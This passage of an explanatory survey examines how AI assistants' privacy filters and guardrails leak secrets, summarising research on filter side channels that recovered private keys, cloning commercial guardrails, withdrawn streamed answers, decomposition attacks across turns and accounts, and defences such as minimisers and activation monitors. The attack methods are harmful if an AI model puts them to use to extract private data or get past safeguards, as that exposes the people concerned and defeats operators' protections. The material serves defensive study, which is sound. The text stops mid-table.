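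The auditor refuses if the answer would reveal someone's value in any database that fits the earlier answers. In the example with four values, the fourth might be 5, so the auditor always refuses to give the maximum of the first three, even when one of them is 5 and the answer would be harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a later alternative, in which the auditor works out what each refusal reveals and takes this into account when judging the next question.

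An output filter can't meet the condition of Kenthapadi and colleagues, because it decides after reading a draft that the contents of the mailbox have influenced. A rule that depends only on the request can meet it, such as answering every question about Daniel's absence by saying that the assistant does not discuss colleagues' absences. The client would then get no explanation even when Daniel was at a conference, but the rule must cover those cases too. If the assistant mentions conferences and holidays but refuses to discuss sick leave, the client can infer from a refusal that Daniel is on sick leave.

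### Filters that confirm a guess

A requester who suspects something can use a filter to test the suspicion. Suppose the client gets the assistant to draft one reply that mentions chemotherapy and another that mentions a knee operation. A filter that compares drafts with the facts in the mailbox would stop the first and might pass the second, which would confirm the chemotherapy. A filter that rejects any statement about a colleague's health, true or false, would stop both drafts, so the client couldn't tell from the rejections whether either was true.

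In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used this weakness to attack filters that stop a model from repeating its training data. They use "side channel" to mean a leak through a component around the model, such as a filter, that exposes far more than the model would by itself. Their main target was MemFree decoding, which blocks any token that would complete a sequence found in the training data.

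If a model with this filter outputs a sequence, the sequence can't be in the training data. If the model doesn't output a sequence, the attacker can't be sure the filter blocked it, because the sequence may just be improbable. When users can switch the filter off, as they could in GitHub's Copilot, the attacker can compare the outputs with and without it. When the filter is permanent, the attacker can write a prompt that makes the sequence by far the most likely continuation. If the model still doesn't produce it, the filter almost certainly blocked it.

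The researchers used this method to find out when GitHub had last collected Copilot's training data. They sampled code that developers had added at different times to tqdm, a popular open-source library. With the filter on, Copilot could produce all the sampled code added after October 2021, so none of that code was in the protected set. The share of code that passed rose noticeably at that date, which was also the cut-off for other OpenAI models of the time. The attack succeeded even though the filter probably caught near matches as well as exact ones.

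A second experiment recovered secrets that were not in the model's training data. The researchers simulated a permanent filter for the GPT-Neo models and added 1,000 private keys, of a kind used to log in to servers, only to the filter's table. The attack started from the standard header shared by such key files, tested possible next tokens, and kept those that the filter seemed to block. If a wrong token led to a dead end, the attack went back and tried another.

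Each test was correct more than 99.9% of the time, but with over 10,000 possible tokens at each step, even a 0.1% error rate would leave about ten wrong candidates. The researchers therefore tried the more common tokens first. They recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of 338,000 to 376,000 queries depending on the model. The smallest model yielded as many keys as one more than 20 times its size, as one would expect if the information came from the filter.

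These results depend on assumptions that favor the attacker, who had to know how each secret began and be able to send hundreds of thousands of queries. The protected set also had to contain real keys. The models are long out of date, but a more capable model would follow the attacker's prompt at least as reliably. Training the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence it, would not help because the filter would still check the model's output against the record itself.

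The attack also affects exact matching, which works well for access tokens. Suppose a token has 16 characters, each a letter or digit, and an attacker can see which replies the filter blocks. If the filter blocks only the complete token, the attacker has 62¹⁶ possibilities to search (about 5 × 10²⁸). If it blocks any four consecutive characters of the token, the attacker can find one such fragment in at most 62⁴ attempts (about 15 million), then extend it one character at a time with fewer than a thousand more. Blocking fragments prevents the assistant from revealing the token in pieces, but it also lets an attacker confirm those pieces one by one. A four-digit PIN is easy to guess under either rule because there are only 10,000 possibilities.

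Filters that store earlier requests can leak those as well. Some security filters store requests from all users and reject any new one that closely resembles a stored one, to stop attackers from spreading an attack over several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues tested such a filter on an image classifier with 1,000 images that simulated users had already submitted and 1,000 that they had not. The filter rejected all the previously submitted images and none of the others. An assistant that pooled its clients' requests in this way could reveal to one client what another had asked.

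### Rejection messages that the attacker reads

All these attacks work even if the attacker learns only that an answer was rejected. An explanation of the rejection can help the attacker further, and *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measures by how much. The study, from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, covers the actions of AI agents in general, such as payments and calendar entries, not just privacy.

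In this set-up, a guardrail (a filter that checks actions as well as text) approves or rejects each tool call and reply that an agent proposes. In the main tests, the attacker wants the agent to do something the user never requested. The attacker can alter the results that tools return and the user's messages before the agent sees them, but can't change the guardrail's authentic copy of the user's request. When the guardrail rejects a proposal, both the agent and the attacker read its message.

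Suppose a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by €100, from €1,100 to €1,200, but the attacker has added an instruction to pay it into a different account. The agent proposes a payment with the correct new amount and the attacker's account, and the guardrail rejects it. The researchers compare three possible messages:

| Rejection message | What the agent does | What the attacker does |
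|---|---|---|
| A fixed sentence: the request can't be completed as it stands | Gives up on the rent increase | Learns only that the guardrail rejected the payment |
| The rule: the new account appears only in the notice, and a recipient must appear in at least two transaction records | Looks for a second record | Forges one, and receives the rent |
| What the user authorised: a new amount for the existing rent payment, but not a new recipient | Pays €1,200 to the old account | Finds no condition to satisfy with a false claim |

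The explanation of the rule fails because it reveals a test that the attacker can pass by inventing evidence. The third message describes the permitted action instead. The researchers ran a task of this kind five times with each guardrail. The agent never completed the rent increase after the fixed message, but it did in four of the five runs with FORK's messages.

FORK produces such messages by having a guardrail and an attacker improve against each other. Each side builds a library of written advice, and no model's weights change. The guardrail's library covers what to reject and how to word a rejection. Each of the 65 training cases paired a legitimate goal with a harmful one in the same setting, so a guardrail that rejected everything would fail half of each case. The attacker had five attempts at each harmful goal and could read all the messages from earlier attempts. A program checked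 what had happened in the simulated environment, and a language model drew lessons from the results.

A guardrail trained only against the newest attacker might become vulnerable again to older ones, so the researchers kept every version of both sides. If M_ij is the share of harmful goals that attacker version *i* achieves against guardrail version *j*, they chose attackers in the proportions *x* that solve

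max over x, min over y, of xᵀMy

where *y* gives the proportions of guardrail versions. This is the mix of attackers that does best against the guardrails most able to resist it. A small random component kept every old version in play.

The main comparison of messages used Qwen3-Next-80B for the agent, Qwen3-32B for the guardrail, and GLM-5 for the attacker. The benchmark had 474 scenarios of this kind. An attack counted as successful if the harmful action took effect in at least one of five attempts, and a legitimate task counted as completed if at least one attempt completed it.

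| Guardrail | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Legitimate tasks completed without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| FORK, with learned decisions and messages | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |
| FORK, trained with an attacker who couldn't read the messages | 39.5% | 61.9% | 78.5% |

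Explanations raised attack success by nine percentage points, or roughly 40 scenarios, and helped the agent complete only 1.5 points more of its legitimate tasks under attack. The guardrail's hand-written rules already prohibited revealing how it detected attacks and suggesting steps that an attacker could satisfy with an unsupported claim, so a general instruction to word rejections carefully was not enough. With FORK, attack success was about the same as with the fixed message, and the agent completed nearly ten points more of its legitimate tasks under attack. FORK's benefit largely disappeared when the attacker used in training couldn't read the rejection messages.

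FORK's guardrail had also learned new rules for deciding what to reject, so these figures alone don't show that its messages are safe. A separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail isolated the effect of the messages by applying the learned rules first with the fixed message and then with the learned ones. Attack success hardly changed, from 22.6% to 22.1%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 60.1% to 86.1%. This is the best evidence in the study that a message can help an agent recover without helping an attacker who reads it. However, each trained version comes from a single training run, and attackers who prepared specifically against the finished guardrail might do better.

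It is also unclear how much of the harm from explanations came from the attacker reading them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with fixed attacks that don't respond to messages, explanations still raised attack success from 1.2% to 2.7%, a larger relative increase than the one from 30.3% to 39.3%. An agent that the attacker has already misled may itself use an explanation to get the harmful action approved.

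FORK's rejection messages can also contain private details. In one of the rent runs, the message to the agent identified which transaction was the rent and which was a Spotify subscription, and included amounts and account numbers. The attacker in that test had already seen these details in the banking tool's output. But a client has not seen the manager's mailbox, so an equally detailed rejection message would leak private information if the assistant passed it on. The study counts only harmful goals that take effect, so a private detail in a message would not normally count against the guardrail.

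One of FORK's learned rules does address confidentiality. If a rejection depends on a secret list, such as the destinations an operator has approved, the message may say only that the user's item is not on the list. It must not name other items, say how many there are, or confirm or deny further candidates, because a series of denials can reveal the list. Denials can also reveal why Daniel is absent. If the assistant truthfully tells the client that he is not on holiday and not on a course, each denial makes illness a more likely explanation. A safer message would state what the manager authorised: "This reply covers the new test date."

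### Copying the filter's decisions

An attacker who can see enough of a filter's verdicts can train a copy of it, then test wording on the copy without alerting anyone. Yao, Xia and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (2025). They could only send prompts and read the final outputs.

The copy was a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It produced responses to a batch of prompts, the commercial system scored them, and the researchers used the scores as rewards in training. They then picked the prompts where the copy and the commercial system disagreed most, and had the copy combine or alter them to make new training examples. This concentrated the training near the boundary between what the commercial system accepted and what it refused. For the attack on ChatGPT, 600 rounds of training cost less than $85 in fees.

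Yao and colleagues report that the copies matched the original systems' rules at a rate above 0.92, but they measured this with multiple-choice questions about ethical values, which give only indirect evidence about a filter's decisions. In a more direct test, the copies distinguished harmless prompts from malicious ones with 84% to 90% accuracy. The copies were also much more permissive than the originals. On one set of malicious prompts, ChatGPT's outputs received an average harm score of 0.025 from a standard safety classifier, compared with 0.201 for the copy's outputs. The attack therefore reproduces much of a system's behaviour cheaply, but the original could still reject a draft that the copy accepts.

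The study used attempts to bypass safety rules and to plant instructions, and didn't test privacy filters. A client who receives a few emails from the manager's assistant would have far too little data to train a copy of the filter. The risk is greater for a public chat assistant, which answers anyone and shows its refusals. If a company uses a filter that anyone can buy or download, an attacker can run that filter instead of training a copy, but still wouldn't know the company's own privacy constraints. Yao and colleagues suggest watching for suspicious patterns of queries, obscuring responses to them and changing the filter's rules over time, but didn't test these countermeasures.

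### Answers withdrawn after the reader has seen them

Some chat systems display an answer as the model writes it and check the text at the same time. If the text fails the check, the system removes it, but the user may already have read it. Evron's *LLM Flowbreaking*, a 2024 report from the security company Knostic, describes this in Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. Both showed several lines of an answer, then replaced them with a different answer or an error message. The deleted text had already reached the user's computer and was still visible in the browser's developer tools.

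Clicking the stop button while ChatGPT was answering also seemed to stop the check, so the partial answer stayed on the screen. Evron's explanation is an outsider's guess about how the systems work. The published examples concern offensive terms and rule-breaking prompts, not private data, and the prompts often stopped working within hours or weeks. Knostic sells access controls for language models, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

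Microsoft offers customers this kind of design. *Content streaming*, the documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, describes a default mode that filters text before displaying it. It also describes an asynchronous mode, for applications that need fast responses, that can remove text after displaying it. Microsoft warns customers in *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters* that the delay in asynchronous mode could let users see harmful passages before the filter flags them.

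Microsoft's documentation still offered both modes in April 2026, so customers can choose late removal, which trades some safety for speed. The documentation covers a service for developers and doesn't show how Microsoft 365 Copilot handled its answers or whether it still withdraws them. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's behaviour.

Late removal is especially unsuitable for private facts because, as Evron points out, a system can display all of a short secret before the filter has enough text to judge it. If a chat assistant displayed the sentence about Daniel's chemotherapy and then replaced it with a revised version, the client would have both, and the deletion would show which part was confidential. The manager's assistant avoids this as long as the system holds each email until the full text has passed the filter.

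## Questions spread over several turns

A client who gets no answer about Daniel's absence can instead ask whether Daniel can join a call, whether he is still coming to a trade fair in Lisbon, and who will handle the test reports. An honest client might need any of these answers. The table uses invented probabilities and again starts from a 2% belief that Daniel is seriously ill.

| What the reply says | Probability if ill | Probability if not ill | Likelihood ratio | Client's belief afterwards |
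|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar: Daniel has no free time before mid-March | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 8% |
| Travel: he has cancelled his trip to Lisbon | 0.75 | 0.15 | 5 | 9% |
| Workload: two colleagues have taken over his work | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 11% |
| All three | 0.36 | 0.003 | 120 | 71% |

Together, the three replies leave few explanations other than a long absence, although each has an innocent explanation on its own. A full calendar suggests a busy engineer, and a cancelled trip suggests a tight budget, but a busy engineer would not have handed over his work.

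Suppose the filter rejects any reply that raises the client's belief by 20 percentage points or more. Each of these three replies raises it by less than 10 points when judged alone, so all three pass at the first attempt and the requery loop never starts. Even if someone noticed the problem at the third reply, the client would already have the first two.

We get 71% by assuming that the replies are independent once we know whether Daniel is ill. But parental leave would explain all three. If that possibility doubled the chance of getting all three replies when Daniel is healthy, the client's belief that he is ill would be 55%, still far higher than any single reply could make it.

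### Attackers who only need to infer

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of questioner an inferential adversary. An inferential adversary succeeds by learning the forbidden fact, even if every output is acceptable. The paper contrasts this with a security adversary, who succeeds by making the model produce a forbidden output. A filter that stops every forbidden output defeats a security adversary but may do nothing against an inferential one.

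Their decomposition attack automates the questioning. The attacker uses a model of its own, which can be much weaker than the model it questions, and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker's model breaks the forbidden question into several harmless-looking questions that each make sense alone.
2. It sends them separately, so the filters see one at a time.
3. It extracts the useful part of each answer and adds it to its notes.
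4. It writes another round of questions in the light of those notes.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, it answers the original question from the notes.

To measure success, the researchers compare the probability that the attacker's model gives to the correct answer before the attack (p₀) and after it (p₁):

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The factor p₁ keeps a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% from counting as much as a rise from 10% to 90%. With natural logarithms, the first rise scores 0.02 and the second scores 1.98.

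Glukhov and colleagues tested decomposition on hazardous knowledge rather than personal data, using multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that safety filters flag when asked directly. They compared it with PAIR, which keeps rewriting one prompt until it gets past a model's safeguards. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for PAIR. On chemistry the scores were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that chance could explain. Decomposition triggered the filters about 0.3 times per attack, compared with 1.2 times for PAIR in biology and 2.1 in chemistry. An attack typically took six questions.

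The conference version, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2025), used 744 questions, four target models and more filters, and decomposition again did best. It often failed when the smaller questions lacked necessary context, or when the forbidden question asked for a single fact that couldn't be usefully split. An illness is easier to ask about indirectly because it affects a person's calendar, travel and workload. The models are old, but an attacker with a better model should write better questions.

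### A limit on total leakage

To stop an inferential adversary, a system has to limit what the answers reveal together. Glukhov and colleagues call such a limit information censorship. A mechanism meets it for k questions at level ε if, for every starting belief under consideration and every set of k questions,

average over possible answers of Σ p₁(a) log(p₁(a) / p₀(a)) ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the forbidden conclusions a. An attacker who becomes more certain of a permitted conclusion does not use up the limit.

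Checking every combination of k questions is impractical, so the researchers also work out what happens if a system limits each answer separately to ε. The total is then at most

kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₖ

where Dⱼ measures how much answer j depends on the earlier answers in ways that the secret does not explain. If the secret alone determines the answers, or they are otherwise independent given the secret, these terms are zero and the limit grows in proportion to the number of questions. The theorem assumes that the mechanism cannot see the earlier questions, since an attacker can start a new conversation for each one. It covers a list of questions fixed in advance, although the attack itself writes its second round after reading the first answers.

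One mechanism that meets the limit is randomised response, which the researchers adapted from a method for asking sensitive questions in surveys. With probability t the system returns the model's answer, and otherwise it returns something safe, such as an empty reply. For a limit of ε per answer,

t = min(ε / L, 1)

where L is the highest average leakage that any single unprotected answer could cause. Because chance decides whether the client gets an answer, an empty reply reveals nothing about Daniel, unlike a refusal by an ordinary output filter.

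The mechanism makes the system much less useful. Suppose the operator will accept a total leakage of 0.3 over six questions, the D terms are zero, and the most revealing answer leaks 0.5. Each answer may then leak 0.05, so t is 0.1 and nine out of ten questions get an empty reply, no matter who asks them. For 60 questions, t falls to 0.01. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if empty replies are useless, usefulness falls in proportion to t wherever the system applies the mechanism. A requery loop would undo the protection. If the system made up to three attempts to get a non-empty reply, the chance of an answer would rise from 10% to 27%.

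A second theorem shows that, under any mechanism that meets the limit, an honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know is largely separate from the secret, or if the answers mainly make an attacker more confident of permitted conclusions. This is encouraging for a user who wants the new test date, which reveals little about Daniel's health, but not for one who wants the reason for the delay. An operator would also need to know L, which depends on everything an attacker might already believe and every question they might ask. Nobody can calculate L for a real mailbox, so the theory is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for setting up a filter.

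### An adaptive questioner

Das and colleagues tested whether persistent questioning could get an assistant to disclose personal data. They gave the assistant a task and a person's profile, with each item labeled as disclosable or protected. In one scenario the assistant answered an insurer's questions about a hospital claim, and in another it arranged a job interview. An attacking model played the insurer or the interviewer and reread the conversation before choosing each question. One version of the attacker followed a plan with several steps, while the other chose only its next tactic. An auditing model, which was given the protected fact, ended the conversation when the fact leaked.

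Each test covered 20 people and allowed up to 100 turns. The table gives the share of conversations that leaked.

| Protected fact | Repeated single questions | Earlier multi-turn attack | The two adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family medical history | 15% | 55% | 65% and 75% |
| Confidential meetings | 0% | 0% | 35% and 45% |
| Other job interviews | 0% | 0% | 55% and 55% |

Each person accounts for five percentage points, so the gaps between the two adaptive attackers mean little. The zeros in the columns for the older attacks matter more, because an operator who had tested the scheduling assistant only with those attacks would have thought it safe. With an honest questioner, the assistant usually finished its task in two to five turns and leaked nothing.

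The planning attacker succeeded much more often with larger models, obtaining the family history in 55% of conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model, 65% with a 32-billion one and 90% with a 70-billion one. In a separate test, it correctly identified people's mental health conditions in 70% of cases, counting both open statements and clues. It guessed wrongly about everyone who had no such condition, because it read general remarks about depression or anxiety as hints. A client could make the same mistake and conclude from scattered clues that a healthy colleague is ill.

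The researchers also estimated a leak rate per turn. Let P be the share of conversations that have leaked by turn t. If every turn carried the same risk γ, the share without a leak would be (1 − γ)^t, so

γ = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/t)

For example, if 45% of conversations have leaked by turn 15, the rate is 1 − 0.55^(1/15), or 3.9% per turn. If no more leak by turn 100, the same formula gives 0.6% per turn.

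For the planning attacker in the confidential-meetings test, this rate peaked after 10 to 20 turns and then fell. The other attacker's rate started high and declined. Because γ is an average over all the turns so far, and the longest conversations are those in which the assistant has already resisted, a decline does not show that the assistant became more careful. Das and colleagues acknowledge that successive turns are not independent, although the formula assumes they are.

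The assistant relied on instructions and had no output filter. It often stated the protected fact outright, and a filter would probably have caught many of those replies. The model, Qwen 2.5 32B, is also dated. The study is therefore better evidence that persistence works than of how often it would defeat a filter.

Longer conversations can also leak more when nobody is attacking. In *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), pairs of assistants talked through everyday tasks, such as dealing with a landlord. Without a privacy instruction, Qwen3-4B leaked 3.1 times as much over six turns as over one, Llama-3.1-8B leaked 1.4 times as much, and Qwen3-8B leaked the same amount. A privacy instruction reduced the ratio for Qwen3-4B to 1.5. For almost every model, the leak rate was highest in the first or second turn and then declined.

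### When the assistant remembers

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect what the model writes next. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) measured how much training data three older models disclosed over ten turns while answering with the help of retrieved documents. The models disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as much when the earlier turns stayed in their input as when the researchers cleared them.

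Many assistants now also keep a memory between sessions. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) studied how this changes what users reveal about themselves. They simulated 300 users with 24 personal attributes each, taken from American census survey records, and had them hold 80 sessions with a support assistant. The assistant wrote a summary after every session, but it could read the earlier summaries in only one of the two conditions. A model then tried to infer the user's attributes from the full record.

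Access to memory improved the assistant's answers, but by the later sessions it also made the record more revealing for all four models tested. Users' opening messages hardly differed with or without memory access. But after the assistant had replied, users disclosed an attribute's exact value in 18.5% of messages when the assistant could read memory, compared with 12.1% when it couldn't.

The difference came from a feedback loop between the summaries and the conversations. A user mentions changing shifts, the summary records it, and in a later session the assistant treats the shift work as known. The user accepts this and adds a detail, which enters the next summary. In 38.1% of its responses, the assistant with memory mentioned something from an earlier session that had not yet come up in the current one.

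To test whether the loop reinforces itself, the researchers continued the conversations from session 40 for ten more sessions and had another model edit the assistant's responses. The editing model removed every mention of some attributes, removed only explicit statements and requests for confirmation about others, and left mentions of the rest unchanged.

| Removed from the responses | First exact disclosures per 1,000 attributes | Newly inferred per 1,000 attributes |
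|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 96 |
| Explicit mentions | 50 | 86 |
| All mentions | 37 | 58 |

They also replayed single responses with and without the mentions, to see how each edit changed the user's next message. Removing all mentions reduced disclosure 2.3 times as much as these one-turn effects predicted. A mention therefore makes further mentions and disclosures more likely, in addition to prompting the next reply.

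Filtering the users' messages did not stop the loop. In one condition, a filter rejected every message that stated or confirmed an attribute, and the simulated user wrote a replacement message. Summaries still recorded hints, which the assistant later treated as fact and the user did not correct. Removing the assistant's mentions again had about twice the predicted effect. Refusing to discuss a subject didn't help users either. Users without health insurance refused more often than insured users, and after a refusal the model's next guess shifted toward "uninsured", whether or not that was true.

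The most effective remedy was instructing the assistant not to state, assume or ask about an attribute unless the user raised it. In tests on two of the models, this reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in quality. Anonymising the users' messages or the stored summaries lost much more of that improvement. The users were simulated, although a pilot with eight people gave results in the same direction.

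Users in this study disclosed facts about themselves, whereas the client is trying to learn about Daniel, but a similar loop is still plausible. If one email mentions Daniel's recovery and the client replies with good wishes, an assistant that remembers the exchange may assume the client is allowed to discuss the illness. A filter that reads the same history could make the same mistake, unless its privacy constraint distinguishes what a recipient knows from what they may be told.

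### Filters that keep a history

A filter can catch the three replies about Daniel if it records what the client has already learned. With the probabilities from the first table, the client's belief rises to 8% after the first reply, 29% after the second and 71% after the third. A filter that allowed a total rise of at most 20 percentage points would stop the second reply. The refusal could itself be a clue, as with the query auditors that refuse only when an answer would be revealing.

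Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, describes a simple way to keep such a record. CAMP protects personal details that users send to an outside model. It lists the types of detail that have appeared in the session, such as a name, an employer or a medical condition, and calculates a score:

score = Σ w × (1 + α × d)

Here w is a weight for each type, d is the number of other types in the session, and α sets how much combinations matter. The weights are 0.60 for a name, 0.30 for an employer and 0.85 for a medical condition. If α is 0.2, a name alone scores 0.60, a name with an employer 1.08, and all three 2.45. Once the score reaches a threshold (Panjwani tested 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5), CAMP replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones before sending it to the model again.

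Neither part of this would work well for the manager's email. The system can't rewrite messages that the client has already received. The replies about Daniel contain only a name and a place, which score 1.32 with the same α, below even the lowest threshold. The score counts types of detail, so it misses the illness, which a reader can infer from what the replies mean. Panjwani tested CAMP on only four synthetic conversations.

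A language model can judge meaning, but giving it the history may not be enough to prevent leaks. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this on 119 scenarios in which several agents each held a table that was harmless on its own. One table might link customer numbers to names, and another might link the same numbers to medical purchases. A questioner with a correct plan tried to combine the agents' answers, sometimes for a harmless purpose and sometimes to learn something sensitive. In each cell of the results table, the first figure is the share of sensitive attempts that failed, and the second is the share of harmless attempts that succeeded.

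| What the agents used | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| The list and earlier questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| The same, plus an estimate of what the questioner knows | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| The list and a history shared by all agents, any of which can block | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

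The history helped GPT-5 a great deal, Gemini slightly and Qwen3-32B not at all. The weaker models improved sharply when prompted to work out what the questioner already knew, which is what the three replies about Daniel require. But this prompt also stopped more of the harmless tasks.

Some of the apparent protection in the upper rows probably comes from the questioner's own mistakes. With neither the list nor the history, sensitive attempts against Qwen3-32B failed 31.1% of the time, as often as harmless ones. The gain from sharing histories is also uncertain, because that method added a vote in which one objection was enough to block. When a single Qwen3-32B agent voted several times under the same rule, without a shared history, 97.1% of sensitive attempts failed, but only 57.4% of harmless ones succeeded.

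To save space in long sessions, the assistant in the study by Das and colleagues kept only the last five exchanges word for word and summarised the rest. A filter that works from such a summary could lose a minor remark about Lisbon that becomes important 20 turns later. CAMP starts a new record with each session, so a client can return the next day with a clean one. If a filter keeps the record forever, the total never falls, and the filter will eventually block a client who has asked honest questions for years.

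### New accounts and colluding users

A history of past questions helps only if the filter can link the ones that belong together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that monitoring all of a user's questions together showed promise against decomposition attacks that detectors missed when they judged one prompt at a time. An attacker can avoid this monitoring by splitting the questions among several accounts or friends, then combining the answers elsewhere.

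*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limit holds however sophisticated the filter is. Suppose three accounts each ask one harmless question. They may belong to three strangers or to one attacker, and if the service sees the same messages in both cases, no rule based on those messages can tell the cases apart. A detector that reads the model's internal activations can't either, because the activations come from the same messages.

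A filter can still do well if honest users ask from established accounts and attackers use new ones, but retries remove this advantage. Suppose the filter blocks 1% of honest requests and can't tell them from the attacker's, so it blocks 1% of those too. If blocks are independent, an attack that needs four answers succeeds 0.99⁴ ≈ 96% of the time when the attacker asks each question once. Allowing two tries per question raises this to 99.96%.

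Sun and colleagues tested ten filtering rules on 91 harmful tasks, each needing about four answers, and 11,393 honest requests for the same kinds of answer. They required each rule to block no more than 1% of these honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every rule either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task new to the filters, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt per request and every time with two. In a separate comparison, an attacker who learned only from which requests the filter blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach.

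These tasks involved misuse of a public service, not personal data. A manager's assistant has an advantage over a public service because it usually knows who its correspondents are and where they work. Sun and colleagues recommend reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers. The assistant could also keep one record per secret instead of one per client, and treat everything outsiders have learned about Daniel as if a single person had received it. Three colluding employees would then gain nothing by dividing up their questions. But after one client asks about Lisbon, a different, honest client might be unable to find out whether Daniel can join a call.

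## Designs that leak less, and what they cost

The manager's assistant can leak Daniel's illness because the input to the model that writes the email mentions it. Some designs keep such facts out of that input. Others stop a leak while the model is writing, and others change how the requery loop revises a rejected draft.

### Keeping the fact from the drafting model

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, wanted to prevent what they call context hijacking, in which an outsider invents a situation that would justify sharing a private fact. In their example, an assistant is booking a restaurant table when it receives a message claiming that aliens will attack the Earth unless it reveals the user's age. Their design uses two models:

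1. The user states the task before any outsider can send a message.
2. One model, the minimiser, goes through the user's records field by field and selects those that the task requires the assistant to share.
3. A second model talks to the outsider and receives only the selected fields.
4. If the outsider asks for anything else, the system can refer the request to the user, who approves or refuses it.

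The second model can therefore draw only on

available data = M(task, privacy rule, all records)

where M is the minimiser. The outsider's message isn't one of the inputs, so no wording can change the selection. The second model may still believe the story about the aliens, but it has no other records to reveal.

The researchers used 20 invented people and six everyday tasks to compare this design with an ordinary assistant that could read everything. Each attack was a single multiple-choice question.

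| Model | Private fields protected under attack: ordinary assistant | Private fields protected under attack: AirGapAgent | Needed fields shared with an honest outsider: ordinary assistant | Needed fields shared with an honest outsider: AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
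| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

All four models are long out of date, and the scoring favoured the design. Gemini Ultra produced the labels for which fields were private, so its own minimiser tended to match them. A field also counted as protected whenever the minimiser withheld it, even if the second model guessed the right answer from the options.

The minimiser needs a precise task. When the researchers gave it only a general area, such as health care, the protected share fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even with honest questions. A manager who tells her assistant to "reply to this client" describes the task almost as vaguely. She could let the minimiser read the client's email to learn the task, but then the client could influence what the minimiser selects.

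The problem is harder when the task needs part of a private record. AirGapAgent's test data consisted of separate pairs, such as a type of diet and its value, and the minimiser passed or withheld each pair whole. But Daniel's email gives the new test date and the reason for it together. If the minimiser withholds the email, the client gets no date, and if it passes the email, the drafting model receives the information about the chemotherapy.

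*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) tested an adapted AirGapAgent in longer conversations about travel planning, with GPT-5 as the assistant. Attacks on private data succeeded 67.3% of the time. They succeeded most often on information that was useful for the trip, because the minimiser passed it in full detail and the attacker could obtain it through ordinary conversation. The paper's own design, which replaces such details with more general ones, reduced the success rate to 5.5% overall and from 76.2% to 23.8% for the useful information. The test covered only two invented travellers, but *ConVerse* (2025) also found that information an assistant should share only in a more general form leaked in 90% to 94% of cases.

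Generalising can also remove too much. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) tested the firewalls on conversations about insurance claims, and only 2.5% of attacks got through. But the firewalls also generalised details the insurer needed, and the share of honest tasks completed fell from 100% to 0%. Each of these comparisons comes from the developers of a competing design, and the models differed, so the firewalls' real effect on usefulness probably lies between the two results.

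*Minim* (2026) scores each element of a web page separately for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it, before the assistant sees the page. It still assumes that some leakage remains after sanitising. *AgentDAM* (2025), a test of agents that use websites, found that neither removing unneeded data beforehand nor checking the final output worked satisfactorily. It relied mainly on a detailed privacy prompt with worked examples.

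Systems that keep facts from the model still need an output filter. *GapLeak* (2026) points out that an agent told to use only the data it needs can often still reach the rest. In its tests, such instructions only partly reduced disclosure and made the agent complete fewer tasks. A check at submission removed most of the remaining leaks without lowering task success any further.

### Catching a leak as the model writes

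Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, present Self-Sanitize, which monitors a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. After each token, a small classifier reads the activations and estimates the probability that the answer is disclosing something private. The system interrupts the model when

(1/k) × Σ pⱼ > τ

where pⱼ is the estimate at token j, the sum runs over the last k tokens, and τ is a threshold. Averaging prevents one odd token from causing a false alarm, but it also delays detection. The system therefore holds back the newest tokens and deletes them if it interrupts the model. It then adds an instruction to repair the answer, and the same model continues from the text that the user has already seen.

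The researchers tested this on four open models against three kinds of leak. The figures are averages over the four models.

| Test | No defence | Self-Sanitize |
|---|---|---|
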